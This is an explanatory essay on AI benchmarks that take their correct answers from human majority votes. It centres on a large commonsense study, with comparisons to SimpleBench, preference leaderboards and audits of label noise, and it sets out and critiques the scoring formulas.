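# Benchmarks that take their correct answers from human consensus

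## Where a benchmark's correct answers come from

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers give to different AI models to compare them. In most benchmarks, a researcher or an expert decides the correct answers beforehand. A bottom-up benchmark takes its correct answers from a sample of people instead. Researchers put the questions to the sample and mark a model as correct when it gives the same answer as most of the people did. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) named this approach and applied it to common sense in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They had 2,046 people judge 4,407 short statements, and then measured 35 language models against the majority's judgments.

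### Items, labels and scores

Each question or statement in a benchmark is an item. The answer that counts as correct for an item is its label, and the labels together make up the answer key. An evaluator gives a model every item, compares its answers with the key, and computes

accuracy = (number of items where the model's answer equals the label) ÷ (number of items)

A model that matches the label on 160 of 200 items has an accuracy of 80%. A short program can compare multiple-choice answers with the labels, but free-text answers need a judge. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of short factual questions, a second language model marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then reports the simple proportion marked correct.

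Accuracy measures how often a model's answers match the answer key, even where the key is wrong. A wrong label gives the point to models that repeat the mistake instead of those that answer correctly, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows where the labels came from.

One item from the common-sense study, the aphorism "Eighty percent of success is showing up," can be used to compare the possible sources of correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues asked 21 raters (people whose answers researchers use to derive labels) whether they agreed with it. Twelve agreed and nine disagreed.

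### Three sources of a label

Some labels rest on an outside fact that anyone with the means can check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) shows models a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The label is 4, and anyone can count the mugs to confirm it. Such answer keys also contain errors, but people can use the facts to find them. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, mentions a case from the AI benchmark CORE-Bench, where the evaluators had to raise a model's score after its answers exposed bugs in the automatic grading. The aphorism can't be checked this way, because nobody keeps a record of successes from which to calculate the share that came from showing up. People who repeat the line don't usually mean the number as a measurement.

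Other labels are prescribed, meaning that they rest on the judgement of the benchmark's designers or of experts they chose. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe one such test, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Specialists wrote its very hard academic questions, and further reviewers and experts approved them. Many of these labels still record facts, though few people can check them. Bar examinations work in a similar way, since examiners write each question to have a correct answer.

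With the aphorism, the designer has no such support and has to choose. "Agree" is defensible because someone who never applies, attends or hands in the work has little chance of succeeding. "Disagree" is also defensible, because plenty of people show up and fail, and the eighty percent figure is invented. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models in the study, disagreed with the statement, so it would have been marked correct only if the designer had chosen "disagree".

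The remaining source of correct answers is agreement within a group. The researcher asks the raters, counts their answers, and uses the majority's answer as the consensus label. For the aphorism, that label is "agree", with 57% of the votes, though two raters answering differently would have reversed it. This method doesn't require raters to give reasons or researchers to find the majority's view persuasive.

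### Agreement as evidence and agreement as standard

A majority vote can play two different roles in an answer key. In the first, the vote is evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the voters. For example, if most people who look at a photograph of an animal label it "wolf", a DNA test could still show that the animal is a dog.

Consensus can be very good evidence of the correct answer. If each of 21 raters has a 70% chance of picking the right one of two labels, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Averaging can improve estimates of quantities in the same way. Kucharski retells Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox: the average of several hundred guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The Dawid–Skene model, a later refinement that Kucharski also mentions, estimates how reliable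 each annotator is and uses this to infer the most likely label for each item, alternating between the two estimates until they stop changing. Annotators who often disagree with the inferred labels get less weight. The procedure makes sense only if each item has one underlying label for the annotators to get right or wrong.

Suppose the item asks whether it is polite, in a certain town, to arrive ten minutes late for dinner. If nearly everyone in the town thinks it is polite, then it is, because agreement makes the answer correct in this case. A visitor might find the custom foolish, but could not discover that the whole town had been wrong about its own manners. Kucharski gives a financial example, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate (LIBOR), which was an average of estimates that banks submitted. Traders worked hard to predict it. A trader who knew better than the banks what borrowing really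 cost would still have lost money by betting on the real cost, because LIBOR was whatever the averaging rule produced.

Someone who labels a picture of a wolf "dog" has made a mistake, and it makes sense to trust that person a little less on the next picture. But the nine raters who rejected the aphorism may have thought about success as carefully as the other twelve, and the vote shows only that they were in the minority.

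A split vote does not show which kind of item the raters were given. In their position paper *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) bring up The Dress, a photograph of a dress whose colours viewers reported in sharply different ways. The viewers disagreed at least as strongly as the aphorism's raters did, but the dress had a true, measurable colour. A benchmark designer therefore has to decide what the label means before using the votes. "What colour is this dress?" and "What colour do most people see in this photograph?" are different items, and the same votes might give the right label for only one of them.

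Ying and colleagues point out that many existing benchmarks collect human annotations and use a majority vote to reduce them to a single "ground truth" for each item. The term suggests that the votes are evidence of a truth that doesn't depend on them, which is reasonable enough for photographs of animals.

Consensus is harder to defend as the source of correct answers for a dataset like GoEmotions, in which a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon had people tag 58,000 Reddit comments with 28 categories of emotion. Kucharski gives the example of the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", for which five annotators chose five different combinations of tags. The team kept any tag that at least two annotators had chosen. Only "approval" qualified, so the official label was one that three of the five had not picked. Two votes out of five are weak evidence of what the commenter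 felt. The label is also a poor record of how readers take the comment, because it omits most of what the annotators reported. A language model that the team trained on these labels predicted them better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski's explanation is that the model had learned, at best, the team's rule for combining votes. That seems right, and it suggests that a sensible check for any answer key made from votes is whether the people who cast them would recognise the result.

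A bottom-up benchmark openly uses human agreement as the standard for every item. Its answer key consists of consensus labels, which its designers agree not to overrule. Nguyen and colleagues write, "this evaluation is bottom–up: it is derived from the consensus of real humans". They count as true what people state to be true, in contrast to using a correct label that a researcher prescribes.

The researchers apply the rule even where an outside fact is available. Of their 4,407 statements, 1,602 are classified as "objective fact", including "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church", and the other 2,805 are opinions. An encyclopedia could have supplied the label for the statement about the Pope, but the label comes from a vote, as it does for the aphorism, because the researchers want to know whether a model shares what people take for granted. A vote can therefore serve as evidence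 of the correct answer or as the standard that defines it, and the same votes on the same item could be used either way.

Twenty-one raters stand in for a much larger population, whose agreement is meant to set the standard. Their answers are evidence of what that population thinks, but an unlucky sample could make the label "agree" wrong. Because the label is only about what the population thinks, it can't be wrong about success.

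### Two neighbours of the approach

Leaderboards of user preference also draw on large numbers of people. On LMArena, the best known, a user writes a message, two randomly chosen models reply, and the user picks the reply they like better. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their matchups. LMArena has no answer key. A user who asks about the aphorism may choose the livelier or better organised reply whichever side it takes, so the ratings rank models by appeal and don't show which answer most people would give to a question.

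For the 24 models in their study that had an Elo rating, Nguyen and colleagues compared the rating with a score for how well a model shares and predicts the majority's answers. The correlation was 0.22 and not statistically significant, but with so few models a moderate link remains possible (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.57). Users preferred one version of GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 in about 63% of encounters, even though the two models scored nearly the same against the human majority (78.4% and 76.8%).

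Some automated benchmarks take a vote among AI models. The models write the questions, answer them and grade one another's answers, and a program combines the grades, giving more weight to the more consistent graders. This is cheap, and it can produce new questions faster than models can memorise the old ones. But it measures agreement among models, which may have learned the same habits from much the same text. Claude 3 Opus rejected the aphorism and also predicted, correctly, that most people would accept it. A panel of models with the same opinions would have made "disagree" the correct answer, even though most human raters agreed with the aphorism and the panel itself would have predicted that. A bottom-up benchmark needs human raters because its labels get their authority from people's agreement.

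### SimpleBench, a designer-made test of everyday reasoning

A common-sense benchmark can set its correct answers without a vote. SimpleBench tests reasoning about space, time and social situations, and includes many trick questions. Its team wrote the questions by hand for people with no more than a high-school education. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, it has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average accuracy over five runs. Each question in the small public set, Hugging Face's *Simple Bench Public*, comes with the letter of its single correct option. Philip, the benchmark's creator, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, wrote on an earlier version of the project's site, Simple Bench, that people with doctorates in several fields had also vetted the questions.

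Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions* reproduces one of the public questions, about a woman who puts ice cubes in a frying pan. She adds four at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five per minute while an egg is frying in the pan. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? Arithmetic gives eleven cubes added in the third minute and twenty in all, and both numbers are among the options. The label is zero, with the explanation that the cubes have "likely melted".

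That label rests on a fact that anyone with a hot pan could test. The word "likely" shows that the designer also made a judgement about how hot the pan is and when a shrinking cube stops being whole. In Freethink's *No, LLMs still can't reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*, Philip gives a similar reason for the answer to another question, which asks how many vegetables remain on a plate that someone has turned upside down several times. The answer is zero because they fall off. The questions about social situations, by Philip's account, call for a sense of how people would probably behave. The relevant facts there are about people, so the designer could have used a survey to help determine the answers.

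People took part in SimpleBench as test-takers. Nine of them averaged 83.7%, the human baseline against which readers compare the models. Philip had earlier run a less formal trial on a handful of people he described as more motivated and curious than average, and the result was 92%. The team acknowledged that it "lacked the resources to recruit enough volunteers" for statistically robust averages. Models have since passed the baseline. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the AI browser maker Tabbit, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% in a leaderboard snapshot of 8 September 2026.

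Those two models matched the designers' key more often than the nine people did. The participants gave a different answer on about one question in six, and each mismatch counted as a human error. In a bottom-up benchmark, if most raters had shared that different answer, it would have become the label. The baseline can't show whether this would have happened on any question, because each participant answered only 25, picked at random. That makes 225 answers for 213 questions, or about one per question, which is too few to establish a majority.

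## The argument for taking the answers from a population

The argument for using a survey as the answer key has four premises:

1. Prescribed labels often differ from the answers people give.
2. In some domains, no answer is correct independently of what people hold.
3. The purpose of the benchmark is to measure how much a model resembles people, or how well it can deal with them.
4. Surveying people takes the choice of answers out of the researcher's hands.

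Nguyen and colleagues cite Ying and colleagues for the mismatch between benchmark labels and people's answers, and make the rest of the argument themselves. The mismatch has the most data behind it, but it doesn't establish the conclusion on its own. It counts against a benchmark only if the labels should match people's answers. A chemistry exam, for example, can be a good exam even if most people would get the answers wrong.

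### How far official labels differ from people's answers

Ying and colleagues tested ten tasks from published benchmarks, none of which requires specialist knowledge. Eight come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The other two, BigToM and the ambiguous-story task from ToMBench, test theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes or wants. Each item has a single official label. They drew 30 items at random from each task and recruited 240 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each participant was randomly assigned one task and rated its 30 items, so about 24 people judged each item.

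Participants dragged a slider between 1 and 100 instead of picking an answer. On some items, for instance, the scale ran from "extremely not supportive" to "extremely supportive". The researchers then turned the ratings into answers, counting 50 or more as yes on yes-or-no items. One task had "neutral" as a third label, so they divided its scale into thirds. If an item had several written options, each had its own slider, and the highest-rated option counted as the participant's answer.

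On average, 63.51% of participants agreed with the official label. On 80 of the 300 items (26.67%), fewer than half did. Agreement varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Agreement expected from guessing | Average agreement with the official label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 43.9% | 90.3% |
| Theory of mind (BigToM) | 50% | 78.5% |
| Detecting dark humour | 50% | 70.4% |
| Typical social situations (Social IQa) | 33.3% | 68.6% |
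| Identifying irony | 50% | 68.0% |
| Moral permissibility | 50% | 66.2% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 50% | 62.7% |
| Same or different speaker in film dialogue | 50% | 58.4% |
| Ambiguous stories (ToMBench) | 25% | 39.9% |
| Social support | 33.3% | 32.1% |

In the social-support task, participants judged whether a remark was supportive, neutral or unsupportive, and they matched the labels slightly less often than random guesses would have. That task and the ambiguous stories lower the overall average. Participants averaged about 70% on the other eight.

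The count of items with less than half agreement can include items whose official label was still the most popular answer. This can happen when an item has three or four options, but on an item with two, it means that most participants chose the other one. Nguyen and colleagues write that relabelling contradicts up to a quarter of official labels, which is somewhat more than this count. Chance also affects the count when only 24 people judge an item. If 55% of the population accepts a label, fewer than half of a sample that size will accept it about one time in four.

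Careless raters might also cause low agreement. Ying and colleagues recommend attention checks, which catch participants who aren't reading, but report none of their own. The simple ethical questions can be used to put a rough limit on the share of careless answers. Random answers to those questions would match the label about 44% of the time. If everyone who read the questions properly agreed with the label and everyone else answered at random, an overall agreement of 90.3% implies that about 17% of the answers were random. At that rate, agreement would still be about 91% on a two-option item whose label every attentive person accepts. Participants got their tasks at random, so there is no reason to expect many more careless ones in the social-support task, and carelessness can't explain an agreement of 32%.

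Missing context better explains some of the disagreement. One social-support item, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is officially labelled "unsupportive", but most participants found it more supportive than not. Another reads "It's been five days, no answer, I'll delete Jmabel", with nothing to explain who or what Jmabel is. Someone who knew the rest of the exchange could reasonably disagree with the participants about either remark. The model sees only the same sentence, so matching the label shows little. But the remedy would be to add the context, since people voting without it would only be guessing.

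Two audits of common-sense benchmarks had already found similar mismatches in 2024. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) collected new labels for 2,000 sentences from ComVE. In that benchmark, a model sees two similar sentences, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", and picks the more plausible one. The researchers showed the sentences one at a time to 244 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and got five judgements on each. All five workers agreed on 1,249 sentences, one dissented on 497, and they split three to two on the other 254. Workers disagreed about "A dog plays volleyball", for example.

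Kejriwal and colleagues treat such disagreement as noise, a term they take from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein for variation in judgements that ought to be identical. Nguyen and colleagues object that people can also hold conflicting beliefs about what is obvious. The audit can't distinguish noise from conflicting beliefs, because no worker judged the same sentence twice. Repeated judgements would show whether someone who finds the volleyball-playing dog plausible holds that view consistently or changes their answer from day to day, which would be noise.

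The team then scored ChatGPT on 100 sentences of each kind, against both the new majority and the benchmark's official key. It scored 95% on the unanimous sentences with either key. On sentences with one dissenter, it scored 90% against the majority and 86% against the official key. On the most disputed sentences, which split three to two, the choice of key changed its score by six points, from 70% against the majority to 76% against the official key. A three-to-two vote is too narrow to show that the new key was better.

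Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) examined 125 items from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a test of general common sense, in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*. Five people rated each answer option on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody saw more than one option from the same question. In 22.4% of the items, the highest-rated option was not the official answer. In one item, Ash retakes a failed test and makes up for it, and the question is how Ash will feel. Raters gave "proud" an average of 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but the official answer was not "proud".

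When people saw all the options together and picked the best, their majority matched the official label on more than 87% of items. This is compatible with the much lower figure for Social IQa in the table. If 70% of people accept each label, the average person agrees with 70% of the labels, but the majority agrees with all of them. Social IQa's labels were also majority votes, from five annotators per item, so a mismatch there is a disagreement between two small groups of people and is not evidence that the designers were out of touch.

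Many of the mismatches came from bad items. Palta and colleagues read all 56 and found that the most common problems were ambiguity and options that didn't fit the question. In one item, Skylar isn't sure the stove is off and goes back to check. The question is what Skylar needs to do before this, and the options are "anxious", "needed to have turned on the toaster" and "good". A survey would still produce a label, because one of the options would get the most votes.

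Prescribed labels often differ from the answers people give, but that difference alone isn't a reason to adopt people's answers. In many cases, a survey is more useful for finding items to rewrite or drop.

### Common sense as shared belief

People usually define common sense as "what all sensible people know". *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a project page from CSSLab, the University of Pennsylvania laboratory that Watts directs, calls this definition circular because we can only identify sensible people by their common sense. A benchmark designer who writes down the commonsense answer has to assume that they are sensible themselves.

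Sociologists and anthropologists have started from the group instead. The philosopher and sociologist Alfred Schutz wrote about the "stock of knowledge at hand" that people bring to everyday life. Gurwitsch explains in *The Common-Sense World as Social Reality* that this stock is social, in that people get it from others and others approve of it. Schutz also thought each person has a "biographically determined situation", meaning their own position in society, so there is no reason to expect two people's stocks to be identical.

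Nguyen and colleagues take their view of common sense from "Common Sense as a Cultural System", a chapter in the anthropologist Geertz's *Local Knowledge*. They treat common sense as a system of beliefs that the members of a community uphold together, so a person has common sense if their beliefs coincide with the community's. They take their account of why communities need such beliefs from the sociologist Siegwart Lindenberg. In this account, people can't deal with one another unless they share some knowledge of ordinary life. They also have to know that others share it, because otherwise they couldn't appeal to it and expect to be understood.

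*Stories in Action*, a paper on how groups manage to act together, gives the example that people drive on the left in Thailand and on the right in Cambodia. A driver near the border has to know which rule applies and whether the oncoming driver is following it. The left is the correct side in Thailand because people there have settled on it.

But common sense also includes plain facts. "Hot things will burn you", a statement from the common-sense study, would be true even if everyone denied it. People also agree more about facts than about opinions. Nguyen and colleagues gave each statement a score from 0 to 100% that combines how close people came to unanimity with how well they predicted the majority's answer. Facts scored 9.38 points higher than opinions on average. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* reports the same tendency towards plain facts about the physical world in its summary of an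 earlier study, *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024), though both studies use the same ratings. The population's answer is therefore clearest on the items whose answers a designer could most easily have looked up.

One response is to narrow the term "commonsense knowledge". *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) separates it from "referenced" knowledge, which includes the meanings of words and facts about particular things, such as the height of Mount Fuji. Three postgraduate researchers sorted questions from two benchmarks into the two types by majority vote. The narrower term still covers plenty of facts that don't depend on what people believe, such as "mountains are high". People's use of the word "high" settles how high something must be to count, but it doesn't affect the height of mountains.

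It helps more to separate what is true from what people believe, as with the colour of The Dress. The sociological account covers only beliefs, and a community can share a false belief. *‘A matter of commonsense’*, a history of the 1957 polio epidemic in Coventry, cites the anthropologist Kate Crehan on the Italian phrase *senso comune*, which covers whatever the mass of people supposedly believe, including superstitions. A survey can show that a superstition is common sense by this definition, but not that it is true.

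Opinions raise a different difficulty, because no outside fact could settle whether one should "never go on trips with anyone you do not love", another statement from the study. The majority isn't necessarily right about it, since there may be no right answer. The same is true of a moral item that Ying and colleagues used, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car continues, it kills a doctor crossing the road, and if it swerves, it kills the homeless person inside. The official answer is that it shouldn't continue, but participants were very unsure. Ying and colleagues say that moral questions may have no objectively correct answer, though many philosophers would disagree. Even if Ying and colleagues are right, a vote would replace the designer's arbitrary answer with a popular one, and someone would still have to explain why popularity matters.

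### What the benchmark is for

An answer's popularity matters if the benchmark is meant to measure how much a model is like people. Ying and colleagues adopt Alan Turing's idea that a system has human-like intelligence if its judgements and behaviour are indistinguishable from a person's. They argue that such systems would be useful because people find it easier to work with a partner whose next move they can predict. Researchers and companies could also try out a survey or product on simulated people before paying for real participants.

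A simulation of people has to include their mistakes. For example, most people mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy gaining the same sum, a bias known as loss aversion. A company that consulted simulated customers without this bias would get poor advice about its real ones. If a benchmark is meant to test how well a model reproduces people's choices, the economically ideal answer is the wrong label.

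However, chatbot users often want the right answer rather than the most common one. Someone who asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat doesn't want to know what most people would guess. The conflict is especially clear for factual questions that most people get wrong. Ying and colleagues exclude weather forecasting and protein structure prediction from their argument because nobody needs a human-like answer there, but the objection also applies to ordinary questions about health, money or the law.

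They reply that a comparison with people is useful even to developers who don't want a human-like model, because it shows where the model's reasoning differs from its users'. That is true, and it is a reason to collect human answers, but it doesn't make those answers correct. They also recommend that benchmark designers supply both human data and "bias-free" labels where possible, which seems to me the right conclusion to draw from the objection.

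Being like people is also different from being able to deal with them. Suppose that most patients with a cold expect the doctor to prescribe antibiotics. A doctor can handle the conversation well by knowing about this expectation without sharing it, but a simulated patient for training doctors should share it. Consensus labels suit the simulated patient, whose answers should be the ones that patients give. It is better to test the doctor on predicting those answers.

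No experiment could refute a premise about what a designer wants to measure. But readers could mistake a high score for likeness to people's answers as a sign that the model's answers are correct. Closeness to the majority also correlates only weakly with users' preferences on LMArena, which is another reason not to treat the score as a general measure of quality.

### What the researcher still decides

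In a bottom-up benchmark, raters supply the answer for a statement such as "eighty percent of success is showing up", but the researchers still choose which statements to include. The 4,407 statements in the common-sense study include 709 aphorisms from books, 668 statements from US campaign emails, 290 from news media, 1,462 from online participants and 1,278 from two databases built for AI research. Nguyen and colleagues found that almost all the models scored higher on facts alone and lower on figures of speech. The same models could therefore have scored better on a set with fewer aphorisms, even if every rater had given the same answers.

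The wording and the way of asking also affect the answers, and so can any extra material that raters see. The study asked whether "most other people" would agree with a statement, and left raters to decide which people that meant. Palta and colleagues had people rate each option on its own and also choose among all the options. The option rated highest was the one chosen on fewer than four in five items. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models sway people's sense of what is plausible.

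Response options can create or hide disagreement. The common-sense study allowed only yes or no, but when Ying and colleagues gave people a slider, 57.69% of the ratings fell between 20 and 80. A yes-or-no format would have recorded many of these hesitant answers as firm. *The plausibility machine commonsense (PMC) dataset* also argues for graded answers, on the grounds that plausibility is subjective.

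Kejriwal and colleagues compared two answer formats on TG-CSR, a benchmark about everyday situations such as planning a holiday. Its developers wrote the questions and both the "correct" and "incorrect" options (Santos, Shen and colleagues, 2022, *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*). For the comparison, six annotators answered once on a four-point scale and once with true or false. The researchers converted the four-point answers to yes or no, counting "not sure" as no, and worked out how often each annotator said yes. On questions about bad weather, the standard deviation of these rates was 0.16 with the four-point scale and 0.05 with true or false. It was also lower with true or false in two of the other three topics.

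Finally, the researchers choose whose answers to use, in this case those of English-speaking US residents on Mechanical Turk, and how to combine them. Nguyen and colleagues define the majority as at least half, so an exact tie counts as "agree". Some researchers would rather keep the whole spread of answers than reduce it to one label.

Defenders of the approach can reply that these choices are visible, and that others can change them and rerun the analysis. Nguyen and colleagues published their data and code, so a critic who dislikes the campaign emails can remove them and recompute every score. Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues (2023), in *TG-CSR*, likewise released the labels of all six annotators. Kejriwal and colleagues say that most common-sense benchmarks don't provide labels from several individuals, and that many papers are vague about whether more than one person labelled each item.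 They urge designers to publish all the labels.

With published data, anyone can drop items or require a larger majority, but changing the wording, response scale or group of respondents requires a new survey. Palta and colleagues paid $1,052 for judgements on 250 items, or about $4 an item. Researchers can also rerun an analysis in several ways and pick the version they like best, unless they commit to their choices beforehand.

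A designer could guess what most people think, but a survey is more reliable on some topics. CSSLab found that people systematically overestimate how many others share religious beliefs, though their guesses on technical topics were almost perfect on average. With a survey, the researcher no longer decides the individual answers but still chooses the questions.

### Where the argument goes through

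The argument works best for conventions, such as table manners, the meaning of a gesture or which side of the road to drive on, because the group's practice makes the answer correct. A model that gets a convention wrong will have trouble dealing with that group. The argument works equally well for items that ask what most people believe, because a survey is the natural way to find out.

For proverbs, matters of taste and contested moral questions, the conclusion is narrower. Consensus labels are a suitable answer key for a model that is supposed to resemble or simulate the people surveyed, but they don't justify calling the minority's answer a mistake. The same applies to questions about how someone like Ash will feel, as long as the score measures how closely a model shares people's expectations.

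For factual questions, the argument holds only if the benchmark tests what people take for granted. If it is meant to measure what a model knows about the world, the votes are only evidence, and the designer should overrule them when better evidence is available. The item about Skylar's stove needs rewriting before anyone votes on it.

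## Scoring a model against the majority

Whiting and Watts developed their scoring method in 2024 to measure common sense in people. Nguyen and colleagues later put the same questions to language models and scored the answers with the same formulas. A model counts as one more respondent in the survey, so readers can compare its score directly with a person's.

### The survey

Whiting and Watts recruited 2,141 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk between 2 and 14 September 2022, all but ten from the United States. They kept the 2,046 who declared their answers honest and not random and who also took two psychological tests. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of the eyes. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of problems with a tempting but wrong first answer.

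Each person judged 50 statements picked at random from a set of 4,407. This produced 102,300 judgements, or about 23 per statement. The statements came from seven sources and have a median length of 11 words. For example, "A ball is round" came from ConceptNet, one of the AI databases, and an online participant wrote "If alex sees a bat he will poke the bat" to complete a sentence.

In *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides explaining the method, Liu (2024) stresses that these statements are only candidates for common sense. Somebody found each one self-evident, or at least plausible enough to try to persuade others of it. Such a collection probably contains more statements that people accept than reject, so a respondent could do fairly well by agreeing with everything.

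Raters answered yes or no to two questions about each statement: "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Do you think most people would agree with this statement?" They also gave a reason for each answer and said whether they considered the statement common sense, but neither affects the scores.

Nguyen and colleagues asked each model the same two questions about all 4,407 statements. They put each question in a separate chat, so that a model's opinion couldn't influence its prediction, and told the model to begin its answer with yes or no. They then compared the model's probabilities for the two words and took the more likely one as its answer. For models whose probabilities weren't available, including Claude 3 and GPT-5, they asked the same question repeatedly and used the more frequent answer.

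### From yes and no to a percentage

The consensus label depends only on the raters' answers to the agreement question. A statement is labeled "agree" if at least half of its raters agreed with it, and "disagree" otherwise. A label counts the same whether the vote was unanimous or 12 to 9.

A respondent, whether a person or a model, then gets three scores:

consensus score = (number of statements where the respondent's own answer equals the label) ÷ (number of statements judged)

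awareness score = (number of statements where the respondent's prediction equals the label) ÷ (number of statements judged)

commonsensicality = √(consensus score × awareness score)

Suppose someone judges ten statements. Their own answers match the majority's on seven, and they correctly predict the majority's answer on nine. Their consensus score is 0.7 and their awareness score is 0.9. Their commonsensicality is the square root of the product of these scores, √0.63, or about 79%.

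A respondent can get one point and miss the other on the same statement. For example, 89% of raters agreed that "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", and all the raters thought that most people would agree. The few who disagreed missed the consensus point but got the awareness point.

The square root of the product is called the geometric mean. Liu explains that Whiting and Watts chose it to emphasise that both parts should be high. A person who predicted every majority correctly but disagreed with all of them would score 0%, whereas an ordinary average would give them 50%. The choice matters much less when the two parts are close. In the ten-statement example, the ordinary average is 80%, and for GPT-5 the two averages differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

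### Why predictions count

The test includes a prediction, rather than checking only whether respondents agree with the majority, because of Lindenberg's point that people also have to know which beliefs others share. A new employee may agree with everyone in the office that meetings should start on time, but wrongly think that the others don't care. The employee then can't rely on the shared belief when planning their day or complaining about a late colleague.

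Watts told Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, that we rarely have to say which of our beliefs we consider common sense or who else we think holds them. The second survey question requires respondents to do part of this for every statement.

In theory, the questions could continue forever. Liu mentions common knowledge from rational choice theory, where I know something, I know that you know it, I know that you know that I know it, and so on. Whiting and Watts stop after one step, which seems sensible for a survey, since few people could give a useful answer about what most people think most people think.

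The prediction often adds little information about a model. The models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time, so most of their awareness points repeat their consensus points. The two answers differed mostly on aphorisms. On "Life is not separate from death it only seems that way", 19 of the 35 models gave one answer for themselves and the opposite answer for most people.

The awareness score can still separate respondents who know they are in the minority from those who don't. LLaMA-3-8B had the largest gap between the two scores, with 57.2% for consensus and 66.5% for awareness. GPT-5 had the next largest, with 71.9% and 79.6%.

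### How people and models scored

People's commonsensicality scores varied considerably. According to Liu, age, gender, education, income and political leaning had little effect on them. Social perceptiveness, which the eyes test measures, and critical reasoning had a larger effect.

The 35 models averaged 71.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. The table gives the results for ten of them, in per cent.

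| Model | Released | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| Mistral-Large | February 2024 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4 (0409 version) | April 2024 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
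| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | July 2023 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| Flan-T5-Small | October 2022 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 34.2 |

These percentages aren't quite enough to compare a model with a person, because the model judged every statement and each person judged only 50. Someone who drew 50 plain facts would have had an easier test than someone who drew many aphorisms. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recomputed each model's score 2,046 times, each time using only the 50 statements that one person had judged, and counted how often the model beat that person.

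Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, did best and beat 64.5% of people. Claude 3 Opus beat about a third. Of the 35 models, 25 fell below the human median. The ten models above the median scored 79.7% or more on the full set of statements, and the other 25 scored 78.4% or less, so the median person did about as well as a model with a score of around 79%.

With only fifty statements, luck still affects these contests. Someone who would match the majority on 80% of all the statements could easily match it on anything from 69% to 91% of a random fifty. Weaker respondents therefore sometimes win by chance, which pushes every model's win rate towards 50%. The true share of people with less commonsensicality than Mixtral-8x22B is probably higher than 64.5% as a result.

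People also have a small advantage over the models because their own answers helped determine the labels. With about 23 raters per statement, a single vote can sometimes decide the majority. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect by adding each model's vote to the human votes and recalculating the labels. The extra vote changes a label only if the raters were evenly split or the "agree" side was one vote short of a tie, and the new label always matches the model's answer.

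This raised the models' commonsensicality by 1.1 to 1.7 points and hardly affected their ranking. GPT-5 rose from 75.7% to 77.0%, still too low to reach the median person, so the advantage is too small to explain its position. One version of GPT-4 rose from 78.4% to 79.7%, which might move it past the human median.

### What a respondent who always says yes would score

A respondent could collect many points without reading anything, so a score of 76% is weaker evidence of common sense than it sounds. Suppose someone answers yes to both questions every time. Their own answer and their prediction are both correct whenever the label is "agree", so their consensus and awareness scores both equal the share of "agree" labels. Their commonsensicality is the geometric mean of these two scores, so it equals the same share, and adding the prediction doesn't lower their score.

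The share of "agree" labels can be estimated from the scores that Nguyen and colleagues published for three small models. If one model always said yes and another always said no, their scores would add up to 100% on any set of statements, because each would be right wherever the other was wrong. The commonsensicality scores of Falcon-7B and Flan-T5-Small add up to 100.5% on the whole collection, and to between 100.3% and 100.7% on each of the twelve subsets that the researchers scored separately, such as facts, opinions and figures of speech. Qwen2-0.5B, which comes from a different developer, has nearly the same scores as Falcon-7B on every subset.

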